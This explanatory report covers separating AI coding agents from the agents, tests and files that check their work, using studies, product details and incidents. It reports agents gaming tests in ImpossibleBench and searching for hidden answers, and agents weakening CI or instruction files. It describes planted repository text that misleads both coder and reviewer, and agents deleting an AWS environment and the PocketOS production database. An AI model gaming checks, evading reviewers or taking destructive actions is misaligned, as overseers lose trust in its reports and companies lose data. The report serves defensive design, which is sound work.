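In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They then ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable and six never failed, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Some students had made the same logical mistake,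 while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Extra versions could still improve reliability, but by less than calculations that assumed independence had predicted.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among three wrong answers. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. The overlap was also greater between models from one developer or with the same base architecture.

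*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 shouldn't be used in the formula for code review, because part of it comes from events turning out unexpectedly, which affects every forecaster. The 60% is not a value of ρ either, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Both results are good reasons to doubt that models err independently, but the size of the overlap in code review has to be measured in tests of code review.

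### What a company can separate

"A different agent" can mean several things. In the refund change, a company could separate the author from the reviewer in six ways:

| What differs | In the refund change | What it may prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The author has to build refunds, the reviewer has to look for faults | A reviewer that tries to finish the feature |
| Context | The reviewer starts without the author's conversation | A reviewer that accepts the author's reasons for using 30 days |
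| Model | Another model reads the code | Blind spots peculiar to one model |
| Developer of the model | The two models come from different companies | Blind spots from one company's data and training methods |
| Account | The reviewer has its own login | A log that confuses the two agents |
| Permissions | The reviewer can comment but cannot edit or merge | A reviewer that changes the code it is checking |

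A new login or fewer permissions does not change which faults a model detects. For catching unintentional errors, the useful differences between the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it are therefore in instructions, context, model and developer.

### The same model with a fresh start

The simplest arrangement is to open a new session of the model that wrote the code and ask it to find faults in the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft program but could not run anything, and it returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked the result.

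Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 71.6% of the problems without review and 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts. It repaired 21 programs and broke six. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% both before and after reviewing its own drafts, repairing three programs and breaking three. Self-review can therefore catch many errors, but it did not raise the score of the model that made few errors to begin with.

Xiang and colleagues changed the instructions and the context together. Song (2026) tried to look at context more closely in *When Does a Second Model Help*, using ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Each contained five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

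Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session that showed it only the work, but this difference could easily be chance. When it reviewed the work a second time in the same conversation, it scored 21.7%, clearly worse than in the fresh session. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it requires almost nothing extra, but these results give no reason to count it as a strong separation of duties.

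Song also varied whether reviewers from other developers saw the original request. The best of them, GPT-5.4, scored about the same with the request (32.3%) as without it (32.1%). A reviewer that has the refund ticket can check the code against it, while one without the ticket has no reason to accept the ticket's assumptions. A company that runs two reviews could include the ticket in only one of them.

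A model reviewing its own work may also favour it. In a 2024 study that Song cites, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models rate their own output more highly than other evaluators do. They tested summaries of news articles, where quality is partly a matter of taste. An error such as a wrong refund leaves less room for favouritism, and Codex did correct 21 of its own programs. The bias could matter more when a reviewer has to judge whether code is clear or a design is sensible. It is also a reason not to let a model choose between its own solution and a competing one.

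### A different model

Xiang and colleagues also swapped the reviewers. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews improved Codex's programs more than Codex's own reviews did, but Codex's reviews made Claude's programs worse, repairing three and breaking 13. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the writer, which fits earlier research that Xiang and colleagues cite on models repairing code. Having Claude write the programs without review also solved slightly more problems than having Claude review Codex's programs, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44).

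The reviewer's changes were final in this experiment, so a mistaken correction replaced a working program. In a pull request, a team can limit the reviewer to comments, and the author can reject a bad one after running the tests. This would prevent some of the damage Codex did and keep the reviewer from becoming a second author.

Song compared pairs of fresh reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The formula then gives a ρ of about 0.31, so the two models' misses were correlated but far from identical.

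Much of the 14-point gain could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. It found 64 errors alone, whereas Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29. On the 29 pieces where all the reviews had worked, Song found that the mixed pair caught 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76, a difference that could be due to chance. On the Python modules, a fresh session of Claude had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%), and every other model was better than Claude only on the tutorials.

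These numbers are rough because an automatic matcher could credit a finding that named the right line for the wrong reason, and because Claude had planted the errors itself. Another model can also add false alarms. Song traced 187 of the 1,995 unmatched findings by the other developers' models to the reviewer's own assumptions, and most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer whose training ended before the author's could raise the same objection to any recent library.

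### GitHub's test on 219 pull requests

The most relevant test for working teams comes from GitHub, which rebuilt Copilot's code review around several independent reviewers in late 2026. 송 (2026) gives GitHub's reasoning in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a bug, the chance that at least one independent run catches it rises to 84% with two runs and 94% with three. In practice, GitHub found that repeating the same reviewer helps less after the third run because a model's training makes it rarely catch certain bugs, so it tried mixing models from different developers.

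ReviewBench is a benchmark of 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the pull requests as representative of GitHub, although the selection deliberately includes fewer tiny, single-file changes. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub gathered possible faults from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged the duplicates, and kept those that met a common standard. An agent's main score is the share of these faults it finds.

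With the same budget of $3 per review, the best set-up that used only one model caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, while the best mixture of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. The mixture therefore missed about an eighth fewer critical bugs.

The measured gain from mixing models may still be slightly too high. As 송 explains, the mixtures GitHub tried can include the one-model set-ups, so the best mixture can never score lower than the best single model. Picking the winner from a longer list on the same 219 pull requests also makes a lucky result more likely. Both catch rates probably overstate the share of all bugs caught, because the list of known faults leaves out any bug that no person, tool or model noticed. Mixing models can still be a good idea, but a team should expect a modest gain from it.

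A company can estimate ρ for its own code by running both reviewers on, for example, 100 changes with known faults and counting the misses. If each reviewer misses 40 and both miss the same 28, ρ is 0.5. The choice of faults affects the estimate. Bugs that reached production have already escaped the current reviewer, so using them makes that reviewer look worse than it is. Planted bugs avoid this problem, but if a model invents them, they may be ones that models easily recognise.

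### Combining the findings

Using several reviewers produces duplicates and false alarms, so the findings have to be filtered before they reach the engineer. GitHub uses two methods. In voting, one call to a model groups reports of the same problem, and the system publishes a finding only if enough reviewers raised it. In the other method, a checking agent reads all the findings, resolves disagreements, and checks each finding against the code, including files that the change did not touch.

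In an example from GitHub, three reviewers examined a change to a program that temporarily stores product data. All three noticed that the code gave the storage time in seconds where the program expected milliseconds. Two noticed that a renamed product would keep its old name. One wrongly warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, but an unchanged file already handled that case.

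| Votes needed | Real bugs reported | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 |

Two votes is the right threshold here, but the right threshold can differ for every pull request, and nobody knows it in advance. The checking agent could open the other file and drop the false alarm without counting votes. GitHub found that this method gave better findings but cost more and took longer.

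Requiring a majority vote also discards some of the bugs that the extra reviewers catch. If three independent reviewers each catch a bug 60% of the time, at least one will catch it in 94% of cases, but at least two will do so in only 65%. The vote produces fewer false alarms than a single reviewer would, but finds hardly any more bugs. Mixing models makes this worse, because a bug that only one model can detect gets only one vote. A mistake that several reviewers share can easily win the vote.

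Anthropic's Claude Code team has several agents search for bugs in parallel and a separate group of agents vote on each finding, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. A finding from only one agent can pass the vote if the voters recognise the bug from its description, which is usually easier than discovering it. Every published finding blocks the merge until someone fixes the bug or closes the finding with a reason.

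Between June and September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, so in most reviews the author and the reviewer are models from the same developer. The result is encouraging for this kind of review, but the team also relies on tests, staged releases and human approval of riskier changes, and nobody has measured how much the AI reviewers contributed to the drop in reverts.

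### What more reviewers cost

GitHub sells three levels of review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* gives the results, and 송 names the models in the two cheaper tiers:

| Tier | Reviewers | How it combines findings | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna | Voting | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
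| Balanced | Three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra checks them | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight, across three models | Another reviewer checks them | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

For a company that merges 40 changes a day, Lite would cost about $8 a day, Balanced $47 and Max $316. Max costs more than 40 times as much as Lite, and its catch rate is ten points higher. The extra cost may be worthwhile for the refund code but is probably wasteful for a help page. GitHub designed Lite for checks during development and Max for a last review before the merge.

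The catch rates in the table are not strictly comparable. Lite and Balanced ran on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside customers, while Max ran on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. In an earlier production test of Lite, GitHub estimated the catch rate from how much human review was still needed, according to Help Net Security. That estimate would also rise if people read the code less carefully after seeing an AI review.

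Even so, the results for Max suggest that the eight reviewers miss many of the same issues. Eight independent reviewers would together catch 67% of issues if each caught only 13%, and a single run almost certainly catches more than 13%. The other possible explanation is that the checking agent discards many correct findings.

The two cheaper tiers each run one model repeatedly instead of using the mix of models that did best on ReviewBench. They can still be good value. In the earlier test, replacing a single reviewer with Lite's group raised the estimated catch rate by 13.6% and cut the cost per review by 8%. But if a team whose coding agent runs on GPT-6.1 Sol chose Balanced, the same model would write and review its code. A team should therefore check which model a tier uses before buying it.

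### Planner, coder and reviewer agents

Many coding tools now divide a task among agents with different roles. A planner turns a ticket into a design, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer looks for faults. This resembles separation of duties, but its purpose is usually to keep each agent's part small enough to do well.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used such a pipeline to rebuild ten Linux utilities from their manuals. One stage turned the manual into a list of features and a set of tests. The next produced a design, which a critic agent checked against the manual until it found no more problems. Where the manual was unclear, the pipeline sent the question to a person. A later stage wrote the code one feature at a time. All the agents ran on Claude models, and the smaller tasks went to agents that started with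 a clean context.

Shafique and colleagues then ran the programs on large amounts of random input. The new versions were typically as reliable as the established human-written ones, and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. This is good evidence that a pipeline built on one developer's models can produce robust code. It is weaker evidence that the critic helped, because the comparison was with human-written programs, not with the same pipeline without its critic. Much of the reliability may have come from the tests and the questions to a person.

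The critic was also controlled by the main agent it was checking, which started it, gave it its task and decided how to revise the design. GitHub's Rubber Duck, released in April, has a similar structure but uses models from different developers. When Claude does the coding, GPT-5.4 criticises the plan, any complex code, and the tests before they run (Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026)). On a software benchmark, this review closed about three-quarters of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. In one case, GPT-5.4 found a loop that overwrote the same entry each time, which would have silently dropped three of four categories from a search.

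A company should welcome these gains in quality, but it should not count the critic as a second party, because the developer who runs the session controls both agents. For a separate check, the platform has to start the review itself, on the final version, with instructions the developer cannot change, and send the findings to someone other than the author.

It also matters whether agents can see each other's conclusions. Song ran an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, and reports that the later agents, which could read the earlier ones' conclusions, merely agreed with them. The trial was small, but it is easy to give the reviewer the code and the ticket without the planner's reasoning or the coder's assurance that everything works.

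### When someone wants the reviewers to fail

The formula assumes that defects are accidental and unrelated to who reviews them. A dishonest developer can learn what the reviewer misses and write the code accordingly. If the company uses a commercially available reviewer, the developer can privately test the expired-card line on it and rewrite the line until it passes. A reviewer that catches 60% of accidental faults may then catch almost none of the deliberate ones.

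Planted text in the ticket, a code comment or the repository's documentation is a more general problem because it can mislead both agents at once. A false note that expired-card refunds go to an approved "settlement account" could lead the coding agent to write the line that sends them there and the reviewing agent to accept it. Using a different model helps only if it happens to be more likely to flag such text, because two agents that rarely make the same accidental mistakes can still both be misled by the same false note.

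Permissions limit what an attacker can achieve this way. According to @IT, GitHub advises against inserting the text of pull requests, issues or commit messages directly into an agent's instructions, and against running an agent's output as a command. It recommends giving such workflows as few permissions as possible and separating analysis from execution. A reviewer that can only read the code and post comments may still be fooled into finding nothing wrong, but it cannot leak a password or alter the refund code. The harm from a false "no problems found" then depends on whether the company lets an AI approval count towards the merge, as products such as Anthropic's Claude Ship now allow (Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026)).

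If the reviewing agent has its own account, an investigator can later find every change it passed while the false note was in the repository and have someone read those changes again. Since November, companies have also been able to identify Copilot's output through GitHub's API, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026).

The best complement to an AI reviewer is a check that does not interpret text. For example, a test could fail the build if a refund goes to any card or account other than the one used for the original payment. Comments in the repository cannot affect the result, so an attacker would have to change the test itself.

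## Keeping the author away from the tests and the rules

A test that checks whether the software blocks refunds to unfamiliar accounts protects the company only if the developer cannot rewrite it. The same applies to the CI workflow that runs the test, the instructions that guide an AI reviewer, the policy that sets who must approve changes, and the repository's protection settings. A developer who controls these can get a harmful change through without using the reviewer's account. Daniel would see passing tests and an AI review with no findings, and would probably approve the change.

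All of these except the settings are usually ordinary files in the repository, so a coding agent can edit them in the same pull request as the refund code. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that agents routinely change tests and CI configuration unrelated to the task. Reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss these edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no figures.

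### The tests

Some edits to tests are necessary. If a test written before the refund change checked that a customer who cancels gets nothing back, the agent has to change the expected refund from $0 to $20. But an agent that can't get its code to work can also make the build pass by deleting the failing test or changing its expected result.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests for programming-contest problems and real bugs from public repositories so that the tests contradicted the task, as if the ticket specified a $20 refund and a test required $25. The agents could edit the tests but were told to leave them alone, and to stop and report any that were wrong. No honest solution could pass, so the share of tasks an agent passed was its cheating rate.

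When the tests for each task contained one wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. When the repository tests contradicted one another instead, it passed 54%, and the eight models averaged 38%. On these contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that satisfied the tests but ignored the task.

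The researchers then made the tests effectively read-only by undoing any edits before scoring. This ruled out cheating by editing tests, so it worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code to fit a wrong test. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks too, a drop that read-only tests avoided.

A company can copy the read-only arrangement by having CI restore the main branch's version of protected tests before running them. But the legitimate change from $0 to $20 then needs separate approval from the test's owner. If every test needed this approval, agents would often be waiting for people. It makes more sense to protect only the tests for payments and access to customer data, and let agents edit the rest under normal review.

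Zhong and colleagues also tried stricter instructions and an option to stop and ask for a person:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Repositories | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Repositories | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
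| Option to stop | Repositories | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | Repositories | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Instructions helped much less in the repositories, which are closer to a company's work. The option to stop was more useful there, although it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It is easy to add, but an engineer has to spend time answering.

An AI reviewer cannot dependably replace these restrictions. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of the cheating, the models detected 86–89% of it on the contest problems but only 42–65% in the repositories. In one case, the agent justified following the wrong test as "backward compatibility", and the model reviewing it accepted the excuse.

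The models in these experiments date from 2025, and the tasks had no honest solution, so the rates don't show how often agents tamper with tests in normal work. Later studies suggest that the tendency to tamper has persisted. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of longer programming tasks, cites a finding by Thaman that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

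Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects. The agents could read files but not change them, they had no internet access, and Gui had removed the answers from their environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, for instance in the repository's history or elsewhere on the disk. Some of the commands Gui counted as searches, such as listing installed packages, can be innocent. The study measured searching for answers, not editing tests, so it does not update the 2025 rates. It does show that the restrictions held when the models tried to get round them.

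The two studies differ on which tasks are riskiest. Gui found most attempts on the hardest problems, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easy in their original form. Both may be right, because the studies looked at different behaviours. A company should therefore protect its tests even when a ticket looks easy.

Where agents can still edit tests, OWASP recommends that CI flag any agent pull request that deletes tests or reduces the number of checks in them. This takes little effort, but would also flag some harmless tidying. It would miss a change to an expected refund from $28.93 to $27.00, because the number of checks stays the same, so a person still has to read changes to expected results.

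### The CI workflow files

A workflow file sets which commands CI runs and which passwords and tokens those commands may use. An agent that can edit the file could leave out the refund tests and still report success, or expose a token. Even an unchanged workflow runs the agent's new code, which may be able to reach the same secrets.

GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes a change, the workflows do not run until a person approves them. GitHub tells that person to inspect the changes first, especially any edits in the folder that holds the workflow files.

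The wait also delays Copilot's tests, so until someone is available to approve them, Copilot has no test results to work from and the engineer can't tell whether the code works. Since March 2026, repository administrators can turn off the approval step, as announced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. GitHub kept the step on by default because skipping it is a security risk, but made it optional because some teams care more about faster feedback.

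How much protection is lost depends on how carefully people review requests before approving them. Anthropic reports that developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands (Help Net Security, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, 2026). Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic checker, which blocked 89%, and the test covered commands in a coding session, not workflows. Even so, human approval is weak protection for a valuable secret. A company can withhold secrets from the workflows that test agents' changes and then let those workflows run without waiting for approval. In particular, those workflows should not have deployment credentials.

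Withholding secrets does not stop an agent from removing a test from the workflow, so the workflow files also need an owner. GitHub can require a named team's approval for changes to chosen files, and the example in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) requires two approvals for workflow files. In a team of three, routine pipeline repairs could then have to wait for both of the author's colleagues, so one approval may have to be enough.

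The company can also have the required check use the workflow from the main branch, even if the pull request edits that workflow. An agent then cannot weaken the check on its own change. However, engineers cannot see a new version of the workflow run as the required check until after the merge, and may have to test it in a separate repository first.

A user can also bypass human review by having a workflow supply the required approval for a change nobody else has read. To prevent this, GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests. At launch, GitHub allowed these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so a company with an older repository should check its setting.

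### The reviewer's instructions

Many AI reviewers take their instructions from files in the repository. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, CLAUDE.md describes the project, and code owners use REVIEW.md to tell the reviewer what matters in their code, according to @IT. A sample instruction file from Anthropic limits the reviewer to five minor comments and excludes a folder of generated files from its reports. An agent that could edit this file could add the billing folder to the exclusions. The reviewer would still run on every pull request but would no longer report faults in the billing code.

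An edit to the rules can weaken review even when it looks harmless. Suppose an agent adds a line to CLAUDE.md saying that a billing month has 30 days, to save the next agent from working it out. If the coding agent and the reviewing agent both read that file, both will accept code that gets February wrong.

OWASP advises companies to review changes to these files as closely as changes to CI, and not to let an agent edit its own instruction files without a developer's explicit approval. An agent could get around a rule that covers only existing files. According to GitLab's guide to reviewing AI instruction files, Claude Code skips AGENTS.md if a CLAUDE.md exists. An agent could therefore bypass a protected AGENTS.md by creating a CLAUDE.md. The rule should name every instruction file that the company's tools would read, whether or not it exists yet.

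The company also needs to know which branch the reviewer's instructions come from. If they come from the pull request's branch, an edit to them can affect the review of that same pull request. If they come from the main branch, the edit has no effect until someone merges it, which gives the owner a chance to stop it.

These protections slow down useful updates to the instruction files. When its AI reviewer keeps flagging the same problem, the Claude Code team fixes the cause, sometimes by updating those files. Agents can still propose such updates, but an owner has to read them. Reviewing them is much less work when the file is short and has a few firm rules than when it is long and agents add to it every week.

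### The approval policy file

Claude Approvals, which Anthropic launched in November, checks pull requests against a policy file that can set how many people must approve and where Claude may approve. If an edit to that file lowered the number of people required for billing code, a second person would no longer have to approve any later change to refunds.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the product reads the policy from the default branch, normally the main one. A pull request therefore cannot loosen the policy that applies to it, but it can loosen the policy for later ones. An agent could get a small policy change merged on Monday under the old rules, then submit the refund code on Tuesday under the new ones. To prevent this, the policy file needs a rule for its own path that requires approval from someone other than the author. Where several rules match a file, the strictest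 applies, so a more lenient rule elsewhere would not cancel this one.

The files that instruct agents need the same protection. If a policy lets Claude approve any change outside a list of risky folders, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md are unprotected unless the list includes them. An exemption for documentation can also leave them unprotected, because they have the .md extension common to help pages. The malicious help.md that SLSA describes does nothing until someone runs it, but an agent may read a new CLAUDE.md at the start of its next task.

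Once a company has met the prerequisites, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn on Claude Approvals. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off everywhere, and merging a new policy file does not turn it back on. GitHub instead lets companies control Copilot's ability to approve through a setting for a single repository, an organisation or the whole enterprise. Permission to merge code does not include control of that setting.

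Keeping the policy in a file lets colleagues read a proposed change before it takes effect, and the repository keeps the old versions. A setting is harder for an agent to reach, but an administrator can change it without showing anyone else first. If a company already reviews file changes properly, a file is at least as good as a setting, provided that something outside the file, such as GitHub's required-team rule, also protects it.

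The policy also can't block a merge unless an administrator has made the Claude Approvals check a required check on GitHub. Its conditions can't use CI results, so the tests have to remain a separate required check. Both requirements are in the repository's protection settings.

### The repository's protection settings

In 2023, before coding agents were widespread, Sathyanarayanan described letting engineers change these settings at will as a common flaw. An engineer could set the number of required reviewers to zero and merge a change, violating the separation of duties without breaking any rule in force at the time. An agent with that engineer's login can do the same, as happened at Bashi AI.

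Sathyanarayanan recommends limiting the number of people who can change the settings and requiring a second administrator's approval for changes to critical rules. Charlie Labs also advises withholding permission to bypass rules from agents. Denying an agent both that permission and administrator rights has almost no effect on its work, because writing refund code requires neither. Limiting people's rights is harder. If the required check breaks during an outage, someone has to lift the requirement before a repair can go out, and the second administrator may be asleep. The company can name a stand-in for each shift, or let one administrator act alone in an emergency as long as a colleague reviews the change the next morning.

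Another setting cancels existing approvals when someone pushes new code. This is especially important when agents repair pull requests after a review. According to Help Net Security, for example, Anthropic's PR Steward responds to failing checks and reviewers' comments, and posts a note after each push explaining what it changed. An agent told to fix a failing check has much the same incentive as the agents in ImpossibleBench. If Daniel approved the refund code before the agent edited a test, his approval should lapse. With this setting, even a spelling correction requires another review, so it is better to let the agent finish its repairs before asking Daniel to read the change.

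## Deployment: keeping release authority from the author

Required approval and protected tests control what enters the main code, but customers use the copy that runs in production. Anyone who can log in to production can change that copy without opening a pull request.

A production credential is a password, key or token that the live servers and databases accept. An agent that has one can release code from its own branch without review. It can also edit data directly, for example by marking a refund as paid, or delete a database. Code review can't catch these changes to data because they involve no new code.

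### How a pipeline releases code without its author

The usual solution is to give the credential to a pipeline account, a login for the software that deploys code, and to no developer or coding agent. The refund change then reaches customers in five steps:

1. Daniel approves the pull request, and the merge starts a build from the main branch.
2. The build system packages the merged code and records the package's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
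3. A deployment job asks the platform for the production credential.
4. The platform checks the rules of the protected environment, a deployment target with conditions attached. Typical conditions are that the job comes from the main branch and that a named person has approved the release.
5. If the conditions hold, the platform gives the job a credential, preferably one that expires within minutes, and the job installs the package with the recorded fingerprint.

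An agent that starts the job from its own branch fails at the fourth step and never receives the credential.

The pipeline account now has powers that the agent lacks, so an attacker may try to use the pipeline instead. For example, the agent could add a line to the deployment script that copies the customer database to another server, which the pipeline can run in production even though the agent cannot. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this kind of attack the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to misuse its authority. Every edit to the deployment script therefore needs an owner's approval, just as edits to the CI workflow files do, and only an administrator should be able to change the environment's conditions.

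Reviewers miss some faults, so many companies also release in stages. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in the UK, defines a canary deployment as running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one, perhaps starting with 10%. A blue/green deployment also runs both versions at once, and the company transfers the traffic after testing the new version. Both methods allow quick rollback while the old version is still running.

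With 2,000 cancellations a month, a 10% canary would handle about seven a day. If the new code crashed on every refund, the company could find out within a day, after annoying a few customers. The February fault would pass a canary in April, when the code gives correct results. The expired-card line would probably pass too, because a refund sent to the wrong account still looks like a successful payment on a monitoring chart.

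Someone also has to decide when to widen the release. If the agent that wrote the refund code also judges whether the canary is healthy, it is checking its own work. The company can instead set a rule, such as stopping the rollout when more than 1% of refunds fail, and prevent that agent from editing it.

Rollback is the safest production permission a company can give an agent. An agent that can only restore the previous release cannot introduce code that nobody approved, although it could bring back an old security flaw. With this permission, an incident-response agent like the one Clinton describes could end many outages by itself, and the permanent fix could go through review.

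### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

In December 2025, an agent with an engineer's production access was involved in a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though such changes normally required it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, and a senior employee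 told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

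An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. But that request goes to the engineer running Kiro, so it does not involve a second party.

In both accounts, one engineer's access was enough to disrupt a production service, so their disagreement matters less for the design of controls than it might seem. If Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake by hand, the case for limiting that access is stronger, because the risk does not depend on AI. Neither account establishes whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but its public statement on the incident includes no figures.

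AWS then introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a peer approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent using that access can still delete an environment without anyone else seeing the command. Requiring approval for each destructive command would prevent this but cause more interruptions.

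Tallam proposes that an agent should always get less authority than the person or agent that started it. An engineer who has permission to delete environments could then start an agent without that permission. Someone still has to choose which permissions to remove. With a role as broad as the one Amazon describes, an agent could lose several permissions and keep the one for deletion. Tallam's trial implementation applied the limits correctly every time, but Tallam has yet to evaluate the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

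### The reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times obtained an email about the site's poor availability from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, and reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes (The Decoder, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*).

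CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the store. An early draft of a document for the weekly operations meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to both news organisations.

Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and a spokesperson specifically denied the senior sign-off rule to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. The denial does not rule out stricter rules that apply whether or not an engineer used AI.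 The 90-day reset described in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* may be one.

Because the rule itself is disputed, nobody can cite it as evidence that senior sign-off works. It would also be hard to apply, because it depends on knowing which changes are AI-assisted. An engineer who takes advice from a chatbot and then types the command might not think of the change as AI-assisted. A rule for every production change to the checkout would apply wherever the idea came from. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have had, and the wider rule would address that problem too.

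### Deleted databases and a release credential

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it used a token with broad permissions on the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

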